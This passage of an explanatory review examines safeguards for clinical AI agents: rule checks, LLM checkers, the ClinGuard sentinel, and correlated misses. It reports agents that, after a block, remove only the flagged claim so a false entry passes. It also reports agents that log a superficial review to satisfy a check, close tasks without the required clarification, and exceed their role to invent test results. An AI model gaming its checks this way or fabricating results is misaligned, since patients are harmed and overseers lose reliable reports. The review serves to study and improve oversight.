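2. In call 8, it tried to record that the nodule had grown and that the workup was complete. A rule objected that the agent had cited the March report for a statement about the June scan. The LLM checker found that a passage the agent quoted from the June report did not exist.
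3. In call 9, the agent fixed the citation and the quotation but still recorded the workup as complete. No rule objected. The LLM checker blocked the write because the June report recommended a biopsy.
4. In call 10, the agent changed the status to "recommendation changed", and both checks allowed it.
5. In call 11, it reported completion and explained that it had not adopted the letter's claim, because the patient's statement had no imaging behind it.

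Rules alone would have let the version in call 9 into the record, and a growing nodule could have dropped out of follow-up. The agent made the error on its own, since it had read the misleading letter but not relied on it.

The checks failed in a case about a possible blood clot in the lungs. Automated image analysis had flagged the clot, and the department's own CT report was still a draft. A scan from another hospital two days earlier had shown no clot. An agent cited that older scan, recorded the clot as "definitely absent" and described the report as final. A rule blocked the entry because nobody had released a final report. The agent then removed only the claim that the report was final, and its statement that there was no clot passed both checks.

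### Why errors remained with both checks on

With both checks on, 17.4% of the episodes with a misleading statement still ended in a high-severity error. Eminovic and colleagues conclude that the agents usually read the misleading information and misjudged it, rather than missing documents. Across all configurations, agents opened the misleading document in 83% of such episodes, and the share was the same whether or not they went on to make a high-severity error. Of 268 wrong statements in these episodes, 156 (58%) cited the misleading document as their source.

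MiniMax M3 had not opened the relevant document before 28 of its 41 high-severity errors, so a rule requiring it to do so might have helped. Such a rule would have added little for the other agents.

The 11 rules mostly test where a statement comes from, so a real letter about the correct patient can pass them all and still give the wrong side of the body. The LLM checker can compare the letter with the department's report, but if they disagree, it also has to determine which is correct.

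Of the 502 high-severity errors, 227 (45%) occurred when the agent wrote its main document and 275 (55%) when it reported the task as complete. None occurred while it was retrieving documents, partly because the scoring counts only statements and claims that took effect. A failure to open a document therefore shows up later as a wrong or missing statement.

Errors at completion often occurred because the agent closed a task without filing a required clarification request. In some of these cases, it had mentioned the open question in its text. When the team counted those cases as medium severity, the average rate of high-severity errors dropped to about 12% with permissions only, 11% with rules and 8% with both checks. A colleague reading the text might notice the open question, but nobody would have been asked to resolve it.

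The errors were also concentrated in certain cases. With permissions only, no agent made a high-severity error in 21 of the 48 cases, while all six did in three cases. In one difficult case, a family doctor's letter mentioned an MRI of an adrenal mass that was normal according to the patient, but no report was available. Four of the six agents made a high-severity error in this case with permissions only, and three still did with both checks.

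Eminovic and colleagues recommend that safeguards flag statements that conflict with another source, require the agent to state its uncertainty when sources disagree, and ask a person to confirm before a task closes. They did not test these changes.

### What the blocks cost

Most blocks stopped a correct action. With rules alone, 71 of 196 blocks (36%) were justified, and with rules and the LLM checker together, 191 of 595 (32%) were. Half of the rules' unnecessary blocks came from a single rule, which rejects any status claim without a defined check. Removing it would have raised the justified share of blocks under rules alone to 53% at best, but would also have let through claims that no other rule examines.

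Results varied between agents partly because some erred more often than others. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made few serious errors, so the rules had little to catch, and 31 of the 35 blocks it received were unnecessary. The LLM checker had also stopped some correct work before the main test, allowing only 16 or 17 of 20 correct scripted runs in each of three validation runs.

Despite this, task success did not fall detectably. It rose by an estimated 3.3 points with the addition of the rules and 1.6 points with the addition of the LLM checker, but both intervals include zero. Agents could usually revise a blocked action and continue. They averaged 11.4 tool calls per episode with both checks, compared with 9.9 with permissions only.

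The burden would be greater if a person had to review every block. With both checks there were 595 blocks in 546 episodes, so reviewers would handle more than one block per episode on average, and about two-thirds of the blocks would be unnecessary. Unnecessary blocks can also lead an agent to give up on a correct action. In the collapsed-lung case, the checks wrongly blocked MiniMax M3's summary four times. It then sent a clarification request and finished without saving the summary.

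Of the 170 episodes with at least one justified block, 41 (24%) still contained a high-severity error. This is one reason to count errors that take effect and not just errors that a check catches. The two checks together made 191 justified blocks, but the share of episodes with a high-severity error fell by only 6.2 points, or about 34 episodes. Some blocks stopped less serious errors, one episode could have several blocks, and agents sometimes repeated an error in a form that passed.

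### A larger checker

The checker, Gemma-4-31B, is much smaller than the best commercial models, so the team repeated part of the test with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the checker, using Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B as the agents. The rate of high-severity errors was 18.2% with the larger checker and 16.1% with the smaller one. The difference was 2.1 points (interval −4.3 to 8.4), so the test could not show which checker was better.

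Eminovic and colleagues take this as a sign that the remaining errors look well supported, so a more capable checker would miss them too. That may be right, but the larger checker also intervened less. It blocked 135 actions, 38 of them justifiably, while the smaller one blocked 240, 76 of them justifiably. The team had developed the checker's instructions with Gemma-4-31B and gave them to Claude Sonnet 5.5 unchanged. Instructions that made the larger model stricter might have changed the result.

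The test also eased the concern that Gemma-4-31B, which had served as both agent and checker in one set of runs, might approve its own mistakes. Replacing the checker changed that agent's error rate by only 2.1 points, well within the range of chance.

### How far the results carry

The percentages come from one simulated system and invented German-language cases, many of them designed to mislead, so they do not estimate how often agents would err in a working hospital. Comparing configurations is more useful because every agent faced the same cases in each one.

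That comparison uses averages across agents, which the team treats as exploratory. The planned analysis looked at each agent separately, and no single agent showed a clear overall reduction from either step. However, the average does not depend on any one agent. When the team left out each agent in turn, the combined reduction stayed between 5.0 and 7.3 points, and every interval excluded zero.

The automatic scoring adds uncertainty because no independent radiologists checked its scores for the agents' work, although the team tested the code on scripted correct and incorrect runs. The scoring also did not cover optional free text. A search of that text in episodes scored as having no high-severity error found 137 suspicious sentences, but none contained a high-severity error.

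The checks may work less well on real records. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review, describes work by Weng and colleagues, who combined rules with GPT-4o to find left-right mix-ups in radiology reports. The system performed much worse on real reports than on synthetic ones with a balanced mix of correct and incorrect cases. Only 0.57% of simple reports and 1.47% of combined reports contained such mix-ups, so false alarms could easily outnumber real errors.

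### Other comparisons of combined checks

Few experiments have compared rules with and without an LLM checker on clinical agents. Hong and colleagues tested rules on MedAgentBench without an LLM checker. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri planted 416 errors, one at a time, in correct runs from the same benchmark, then had a rule-based checker and six open models examine the runs. The table shows the percentage of errors each method caught, counting an error as caught by the models if most of them flagged it.

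| Planted error | Rules | Most LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100 | 100 |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong unit | 30 | 100 |
| Order that ignores a laboratory result | 100 | 85 |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 100 | 95 |
| Clinical value misreported | 70 | 35 |
| Action reported but never taken | 100 | 90 |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 0 | 100 |
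| All errors | 71 | 87 |

Together, the rules and the LLM checkers caught 97%. The rules had no test for a valid code that referred to the wrong drug, while the models often missed misreported values. Of the 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, nine had explanations stating that the agent's value contradicted the record.

The LLM checkers' performance depended heavily on the information they received. Given only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of correct runs and could not distinguish these from runs with a hidden error. Showing them the record's responses to the agent's requests helped most. Adding the agent's written reasoning did not improve performance overall and made misreported values harder to detect.

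The 97% is consistent with the smaller reduction at Charité. Ghafouri's methods judged finished runs and blocked nothing, so agents could not resubmit an error in another form. Most planted errors also directly contradicted the record or the task, while the misleading letters at Charité seemed to support a false statement. False alarms remained a problem. If 1% of runs contained an error, only 25% of the best model's warnings would be right, rising to 63% if 5% of runs did.

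*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) uses language models as its layers, in roles such as nurse, physician and specialist, and passes complex cases to a higher tier. The system outperformed single reasoning models and other multi-agent systems on four of five health-care safety benchmarks. The study compares different arrangements of models, so it does not show what coded rules would add.

*Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* (Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran, 2026) compares ways of responding when a model's output breaks a rule. The software applies 15 fixed rules to the output, which is mostly advice rather than changes to a record. Without supervision, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 11.0% of 200 synthetic cases. When the software only blocked violations, 89.5% of outputs reached the user. Returning the reason for the violation and allowing up to two repairs raised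 this to 99.5%, and none of those outputs broke a rule.

Repair worked much less well for Qwen 2.5 7B, a weak model that broke a rule in 65.0% of cases without supervision. With repair, only 21.5% of its outputs reached the user. It often could not produce the format the software needed to guide a correction. A clinician would have had to handle most of the remaining cases. The team also tried a small statistical model to predict risky outputs, but it added no benefit. This is weak evidence against LLM checkers, since the statistical model did not read and compare documents as the checker at Charité did.

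As in the test by Hong and colleagues, the same rules both defined the violations and blocked them. Wu and colleagues therefore asked an emergency physician to review 50 outputs from a test on hospital cases, in which Llama 3.1 70B had a violation rate of 0.0% with repair and clinician handoff. The rules had allowed 30 of these outputs, and the physician rated five of those as potentially harmful, two of them at the most severe level. The errors included a misread laboratory result, a missed neurological emergency and an unsuitable drug. With one reviewer and 30 cases, the true share of potentially harmful outputs among those allowed could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 34%.

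## How the checks depend on one another

A check can work as intended and still pass a harmful order, because it relies on another part of the system for its facts. The table lists the main dependencies.

| Part of the system | What it relies on | What happens when that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check | Facts from the record and the evidence check | Code applies the right rule to the wrong facts |
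| Evidence check | The documents that permissions and the search let it reach | A false statement passes because the document that contradicts it is out of reach |
| Human review | The evidence on the screen | The reviewer approves an order that looks ordinary |
| Later audit | The entries that software wrote at the action boundary | Some rules are undecidable from the record |
| Thresholds and rules | Audit findings and patient outcomes | The same error recurs |

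### What each check needs from the others

In *From Guardrails to Compilers*, Zheng, Chua and colleagues describe a design, not yet built, for software that tests every step of an agent's plan against clinical rules. One rule forbids the cancer drug cetuximab for metastatic colorectal cancer with an activating mutation in the KRAS gene. Code can block every use of the drug that conflicts with the genetic result on file, but that result may be wrong. If the file misses the mutation in 3 of every 100 patients who carry it, even perfect code will allow the drug for those 3.

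An evidence check can miss an error when a privacy rule limits the records it can read. Suppose a rule bars the agent from psychiatric notes, and only those notes mention that the patient takes lithium. A check with the same permissions would accept the statement that the patient takes no drugs that interact with ibuprofen. The agent could then order ibuprofen, which can raise lithium to toxic levels. A hospital could give the check wider access than the agent has, but a refusal that mentioned lithium would reveal the protected information. It would be safer to send the order to a pharmacist who is allowed to see the notes, and tell the agent only that the order is on hold.

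Checking calls one at a time can also miss violations. Zheng and colleagues point out that an agent can make a series of calls that are each permitted but together combine data in a way that policy prohibits. To catch this, the policy check needs a record of the earlier calls, so it relies on the log during the run as well as afterwards.

The automatic checks also affect how well a human reviews the agent's work. False alarms use up the reviewer's attention, and a label reading "all checks passed" may add to automation bias. According to Zheng and colleagues, clinicians override about 90% of drug alerts that are not tailored to the patient. They also cite a 2024 intensive care trial in which alerts based on the patient's own record reduced the use of high-risk drug combinations.

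Correcting a rule or threshold requires knowing which verdicts were wrong. Zheng and colleagues suggest running coded rules on past cases and measuring how often they permit what they should refuse, or refuse what they should permit. A patient's reaction may expose a harmful order that was permitted, but it can't show whether a refusal was wrong, because a blocked order never reaches the patient. Clinicians therefore have to judge a sample of blocked orders, and they need to consider more than the facts the check used, or they may repeat its mistakes.

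### The amoxicillin order, check by check

In the invented pneumonia case, the allergy list is empty and the agent has not opened the scanned letter that reports anaphylaxis after penicillin. Suppose someone has also logged an allergy review after looking only at the list.

| Check | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Access permissions | Whether the agent may read this chart and propose a prescription | Allowed |
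| Evidence check | "No allergies are listed", beside the allergy list | Supported |
| Probability of the diagnosis | The signs of pneumonia, beside the guideline | 99% likely to be right |
| Allergy rule | A review in the past 24 hours, and the empty list | Allowed |
| LLM checker limited to cited sources | The order, the allergy list and the chest X-ray report | No contradiction |
| Doctor's approval | A screen reading "pneumonia, no allergies listed, amoxicillin" | Approved |
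| Integrity of the audit record | The hash chain that links the log entries | Intact |

Every result is correct for what the check examined, but the order could still kill the patient. The evidence check, the allergy rule, the LLM checker and the doctor all gave their approval based on the same empty allergy list, which was the hospital's only source on the patient's allergies.

Several plausible improvements would not have kept the patient from taking the drug. A second LLM checker with the same documents would have found no contradiction either. Shortening the limit for the allergy review from 24 hours to one would have made the review more recent, but the list would still have been empty. A fuller log would have helped the investigators, but only after the patient had taken the drug. Showing the unopened letter on the approval screen might have worked if the doctor had read it.

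The change that would have caught the order is to widen the source of one fact in the allergy rule:

```
Before:
  allergies = active entries in this patient's allergy list

After:
  allergies = active entries in this patient's allergy list
              + allergies reported in letters from other hospitals
```

The rule already blocks an order when the software cannot read one of its sources, and it would now treat an unread letter the same way. Once the agent or a clinician had read the letter, the penicillin reaction would be among the patient's allergies. Amoxicillin is a penicillin, so the rule's existing instruction would send the order to a pharmacist, who could ask the patient about the reaction or choose another antibiotic.

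A rule that holds a drug order until someone has opened the patient's outside letters works only if the hospital has filed those letters under the right patient and labelled them as outside letters. Code can then enforce the wait, but it can't guarantee that the reader understands the letters. If a language model reads them and overlooks 5% of the reported allergies, the rule will pass the dangerous orders in those cases, even though the rule itself is deterministic. The rule can also delay treatment, because a patient with pneumonia needs an antibiotic soon and may have dozens of outside letters. A hospital could reduce the delay by having the letters read at admission.

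### How often two checks miss the same error

Adding a check helps only to the extent that it catches errors the existing checks miss. For two checks, A and B, the probability that a harmful write passes both is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(A \text{ misses}) \times P(B \text{ misses} \mid A \text{ missed})$$

Suppose an agent proposes 100 harmful writes, and two checks, A and B, each miss half of them. If the misses are independent, B also misses half of the 50 writes that A missed, and 25 pass both checks. But if B misses 90% of the writes that A missed, it stops only 5 of them, and 45 pass.

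| | Both miss | Only A misses | Only B misses | Both catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| B misses 90% of what A missed | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 |

In both rows, each check misses 50 writes in total, so a developer who tested A and B separately would get the same two scores in either case. The developer has to test both checks on the same errors to find out how many get past both.

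In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested whether different checks miss the same actions, using 1,119 written examples of agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. Two LLM judges each missed 59 of the 560 (10.5%). Both judges missed the same 29 actions, or 5.2% of the 560, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. A layer of 174 fixed text patterns missed 13.4% of the 560, but only 7 of the 59 actions that one of the judges had missed. That judge and the patterns together therefore missed 1.3% of the 560, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

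The examples came from computing rather than medicine, and nobody tried to adapt the actions to evade the checks. Yang also stresses that the data do not prove that the patterns and the judges are independent. In Ghafouri's test on planted clinical errors, the rules and the LLM judges together missed 3%, close to the 4% or so expected if they missed errors independently. That result depends on which errors Ghafouri planted, because the rules and the judges were weak on different types.

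A check can also score better on its own without improving the combined system. When Yang added patterns for cloud computing, the pattern layer's own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting escalations as misses. But when the layer was combined with any three of the LLM judges, the new patterns caught nothing extra, because the judges already caught the same errors.

Counting escalations differently can also change the result. One judge let 1.4% of the harmful actions proceed and escalated another 8.4% to a human reviewer. Its miss rate is 1.4% if the reviewer stops every escalated action, about 3.1% if the reviewer stops 80% of them, and 9.8% if the reviewer stops none. Yang found that five conclusions about the checks reversed depending on how he counted escalations.

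### Why misses coincide

Shared sources are the simplest reason the checks depend on one another, as in the amoxicillin case. A shared source can also be wrong and mislead both the agent and its checker. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues, 2026) found that language models often rely on a corrupted clinical guideline over the authentic one. If the checker reads the same corrupted guideline, it may confirm the agent's mistake. At Charité, the LLM checker read the same misleading documents as the agents.

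Shared models can have the same effect even when the sources are sound. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer. In one set of tests, two related Llama models did so on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Models shared errors more often when they had the same developer, the same base architecture or similar sizes. More accurate models also shared errors more often, so replacing a weak checker with a strong one could improve its score while making its remaining errors more like those of a strong agent.

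Checks written by different developers may not fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. Nogueira and colleagues found a similar pattern in code written by twelve language models. Combining five of the models' programs by majority vote gave less than half the reliability gain expected from independent failures, although diversity did help.

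Two checks can miss the same errors because the cases are hard, even if the checks have nothing else in common. A blurred scan of a letter, for example, is difficult for any reader. Yang estimated that hard cases accounted for 32% to 62% of the overlap between LLM judges, depending on the method. A hospital that finds two checks failing together therefore can't assume that a new model will solve the problem.

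Shared rules can also make checks fail together. A hospital might put its dosing policy in the agent's instructions, build it into a code-based check and give it to an LLM checker as a reference. If the policy states the wrong maximum dose, the agent will propose that dose, and both checks will accept it.

The rule for combining verdicts can itself fail. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a small case study on nine substances, examined several agents that voted on an answer. The only wrong voting result came from the fallback used when an agent was unavailable. A hospital would have to decide whether an order may proceed when the LLM checker is offline, and test what the software does in that case.

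The best candidate for an additional check uses a different source and a different method from the existing checks, as when a pharmacist asks the patient about allergies. It also has to be good at the task. In the cloud computing part of Yang's test, the default patterns missed 52.9% of harmful actions because they weren't written for that subject. Even if their misses were independent of a judge's, they would still let through about half of what the judge missed.

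### How a blocked agent can satisfy the check without fixing the error

Returning a blocked action with a reason lets an agent correct honest mistakes, but it also shows the agent how to pass the check. Suppose the allergy rule returns "review allergies first". The agent could open the outside letter, or it could look at the empty list again and log a review. If the rule checks only for a logged review, both responses pass, and the second takes less work. The agent could choose the second without intending to deceive, because it is trying to clear the one obstacle named in the message and finish its task.

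A refusal can make an error harder to find. In the Charité case of the possible blood clot, the agent removed only the claim the rule had blocked, so the entry was still wrong but had fewer visible faults.

Repeated attempts also give an LLM checker more chances to err. If it misses a particular wrong order 20% of the time, and the agent submits that order in three different wordings, the chance that at least one passes is

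$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^3 \approx 0.49$$

This figure assumes that the three verdicts are independent. Verdicts on near-identical orders are usually more alike, so the true figure would be lower. It would still be above 20% unless the verdict never changed between attempts. Limiting the number of attempts reduces the risk. Software can also require new evidence before it accepts another attempt. After "review allergies first", for example, it could check the log for a document the agent had not opened before. If the agent has only reworded the order, the software can send both versions to a person.

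### ClinGuard: a worked architecture

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these checks in one design. The Duke University team built it for coordination work, such as finding a discharged patient a place in a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing care and rehabilitation. A language model drafts each step, and separate software called the sentinel decides whether the step may go ahead. The model has no permission to execute anything itself.

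Every proposal goes through five gates in a fixed order:

1. The sentinel checks the agent's scope and permissions and the patient's privacy.
2. It checks that every claim points to a source.
3. It compares the proposal with the rules for this type of task, including required documents and prohibited steps.
4. It checks that the proposal is complete and consistent.
5. It assigns a risk level and a responsible person, and determines who has to sign.

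The sequence stops at the first gate that the proposal fails. The sentinel can return one of four verdicts: approve, revise, veto or escalate. In the worked example, the agent wants to send a referral packet to a nursing facility, but the packet lacks a screening form that some patients need before placement. The third gate returns "revise" with an instruction to obtain the form. The software drafts a task to do so, and a case manager still has to sign off.

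Each gate depends on the one before it. The second gate can use only data that the first has allowed, and the rules at the third use claims whose sources the second has checked, so an early error can carry through to the end. For the amoxicillin order, the statement "no allergies are listed" would pass the second gate because it has a valid pointer to the allergy list. The third gate would stop the order only if someone had made outside letters a required source. High-risk clinical orders stay in draft until a clinician signs them, so the clinician is the last check.

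ClinGuard treats missing information as a reason to stop. For example, the sentinel counts a patient's circulation as unstable if mean arterial pressure stays below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes, if the patient is receiving a drug to raise blood pressure, or if lactate, a blood marker of poor oxygen supply, is at least 4 mmol/L. If the record lacks both the pressure readings and the drug data, it escalates to the attending doctor. A model may interpret free text when coded data are missing, but any answer with confidence below 0.9 counts as unknown. This safeguard depends on how well the model's confidence is calibrated, and the team has not yet shown with hospital data that it is.

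#### A snapshot of the evidence

Before the agent proposes a step, the software takes a time-stamped snapshot of the data it has retrieved and computes a hash of it. The sentinel checks the proposal against this snapshot, so later changes to the source data cannot alter what the verdict was based on. The decision record also stores the rule versions, the options the agent rejected and the reasons for the verdict. If someone submits a proposal with an outdated snapshot, the hashes will not match.

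The snapshot also preserves omissions. In the worked example, it includes active prescriptions, the latest creatinine result and documents in the "discharge" category, so it would omit a letter in another category. An auditor could later prove that the sentinel had not used the letter, but the hash would not have shown at the time that the letter was missing.

The decision records go into a ledger with signatures and a hash chain. Wu and colleagues call the ledger tamper-evident rather than absolutely immutable, because a privileged insider could still truncate it or replace it along with the software that verifies it. The design therefore adds an outside witness for the latest hash, storage that nobody can overwrite and a read-only copy for oversight staff. The sentinel authorizes no action if the software cannot write to the ledger, so no approved action goes unlogged, but a logging fault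 could also stop the hospital's referrals.

#### Lowering the agent's autonomy

ClinGuard has three levels of autonomy. At Level 0, the agent drafts actions that nobody executes. At Level 1, a person approves each action. At Level 2, the agent may carry out defined, low-risk administrative actions within set limits. The level applies to one type of task in one hospital unit.

A monitoring program can lower the level automatically after near-misses, long delays or growing differences between patient groups. It also watches for unusual agreement between the agent and the sentinel, using the entropy of the four verdicts:

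$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of proposals that received verdict $v$. With natural logarithms, shares of 70%, 20%, 5% and 5% give an entropy of 0.87, while approval of every proposal gives zero. Zero could mean that the agent has become very good or that it has found a way to satisfy the sentinel without doing the work. Entropy cannot distinguish the two cases, so ClinGuard prompts a review when entropy departs from the unit's usual level. It also raises an alarm if every proposal passes and the rules have not changed recently.

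Giving an agent more autonomy or loosening a rule takes human work. The team proposes that clinicians who did not write the rules judge a few hundred past cases, with extra cases near the threshold. Every coded condition needs test cases where it should fire, where it should not fire, and where it should report that there is too little information to decide. Before a new version takes effect, the hospital runs it on stored cases, and a named person has to approve any action that the old version blocked and the new one allows.

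#### What the team has built and tested

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Gates, verdicts, decision records and ledger | Built, and run on stored records |
| Coded policy rules | Built for nursing-facility placement only |
| Interpretation of free text | Built, with uncalibrated default thresholds |
| Automatic reduction of autonomy | Built as a control, but its triggers are untested in live use |
| Outcome monitoring | Specified, with calculations on past examples only |
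| Writing to a commercial health record | Specified, not built |
| Five other workflows, such as specialist referrals | Specified, not built |
| Effects on patients and staff | Unknown until a prospective trial |

The team tested the sentinel by planting five kinds of fault in proposals from its own agent. The expected check caught the fault in 91.1% of 1,000 faulty proposals for synthetic patients and 87.4% of 500 based on MIMIC-IV records. A fault counted as caught only if the check fired on the faulty version and not on the original. The checks caught invented policy identifiers, prohibited steps, outdated snapshots and false claims of completion at least 99% of the time.

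The rate for missing required documents was only 56.5% in the synthetic set. The rule was working, but none of the records contained the screening form it depended on, so it fired on the original proposals as well. A hospital that stores the form in a separate system could have the same problem.

These results show that the sentinel detects the faults its designers anticipated. Wu and colleagues derived those faults from the gates themselves and say that a set from real incidents is still needed. More importantly, the sentinel approved none of the 674 transactions in a separate load test, partly because required documents were missing. The test therefore provides no evidence that ClinGuard would approve sound transactions. The agent revised 656 of these transactions, and the sentinel no longer flagged 1,361 rule violations from one version in the next, but this does not show that a clinician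 had confirmed the corrections.

The sentinel's own processing added about a tenth of a second to transactions that took around 25 seconds, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The planned trial at Duke Health will introduce the system to hospital units at randomized times. Each unit will start at Level 0 and move to Level 1, with human sign-off for every action that leaves the hospital's system, so even a successful trial would leave Level 2 untested. Three team members have a pending patent application for the methods.

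### When good components make a poor system

Testing each part separately can mislead a hospital, whether it is choosing agents or checks. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, June 2025) reports an experiment in which a system built from the best-scoring components made worse diagnoses than most of the other systems tested. The experiment used records of 2,400 patients with appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis or diverticulitis, and divided diagnosis into gathering information, interpreting laboratory results and naming the disease.

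The team first tested eight models on all three tasks, using half of the cases. It then gave each task to the model that had scored best at it. GPT-4o gathered information, GPT-4.1 interpreted the results and Gemini 2.0 Flash made the diagnosis. On the other half of the cases, this "best of breed" system was right 67.7% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the best of the other multi-agent systems and 75.6% for the best single model.

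The problems arose when one agent handed its work to the next. In 7.1% of cases, the gathering agent stopped before it had essential information, often an imaging test. The diagnosing agent then tried to order tests, which its role did not allow, and invented the results. This happened in 165 of 1,190 cases, compared with 5 in the top system. The top system did well with two of the same models in different roles, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to gather and interpret the information and GPT-4o to make the diagnosis.

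The paradox arises partly from how the team defined "best". It scored information gathering by dividing coverage of the recommended types of test by the number of tests ordered. This score favors agents that order few tests, and it had essentially no correlation with diagnostic accuracy. The comparison with the top system also exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the team identified that system from its results on the same test cases. But the choice of comparison cannot explain the whole result, because the best-of-breed system beat only 2 of the 25 other multi-agent systems and 1 of the 8 single models.

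These models are all old now, and later work suggests the problem may depend on the model. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested combinations of agent components, such as tools and memory, on non-clinical tasks. In all six settings, some smaller set of components matched or beat the full set. The smaller set's advantage was 32% for a small Llama model and 19% for a larger one, but under 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, where the extra components made almost no difference. Only the result for the small Llama model had support from repeated runs.

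Clinical results since then are mixed. *MDIA* (2026) reports consistent results between a diagnostic system's first stage and its full pipeline, but warns other teams not to assume this. *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2026) found that errors persisted in pipelines with a fact-checking agent, and that added components did not reliably make up for a weaker model. Neither study repeats the best-of-breed comparison, so it is unclear whether a 10-point gap would remain with current models.

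A hospital therefore needs to test the agent and its checks together, on the same cases and with the same data access they will have in use. It also needs to retest them when any part changes, since a checker that works well with one agent's summaries may miss errors in another's. There is still little research on the boundary between agents and their checks. *VITAL* (2026), a review of validation for AI agents in drug development and clinical trials, found that 35% of sources discussed dividing work among several agents, but only 4% discussed limits on autonomy and approval gates.
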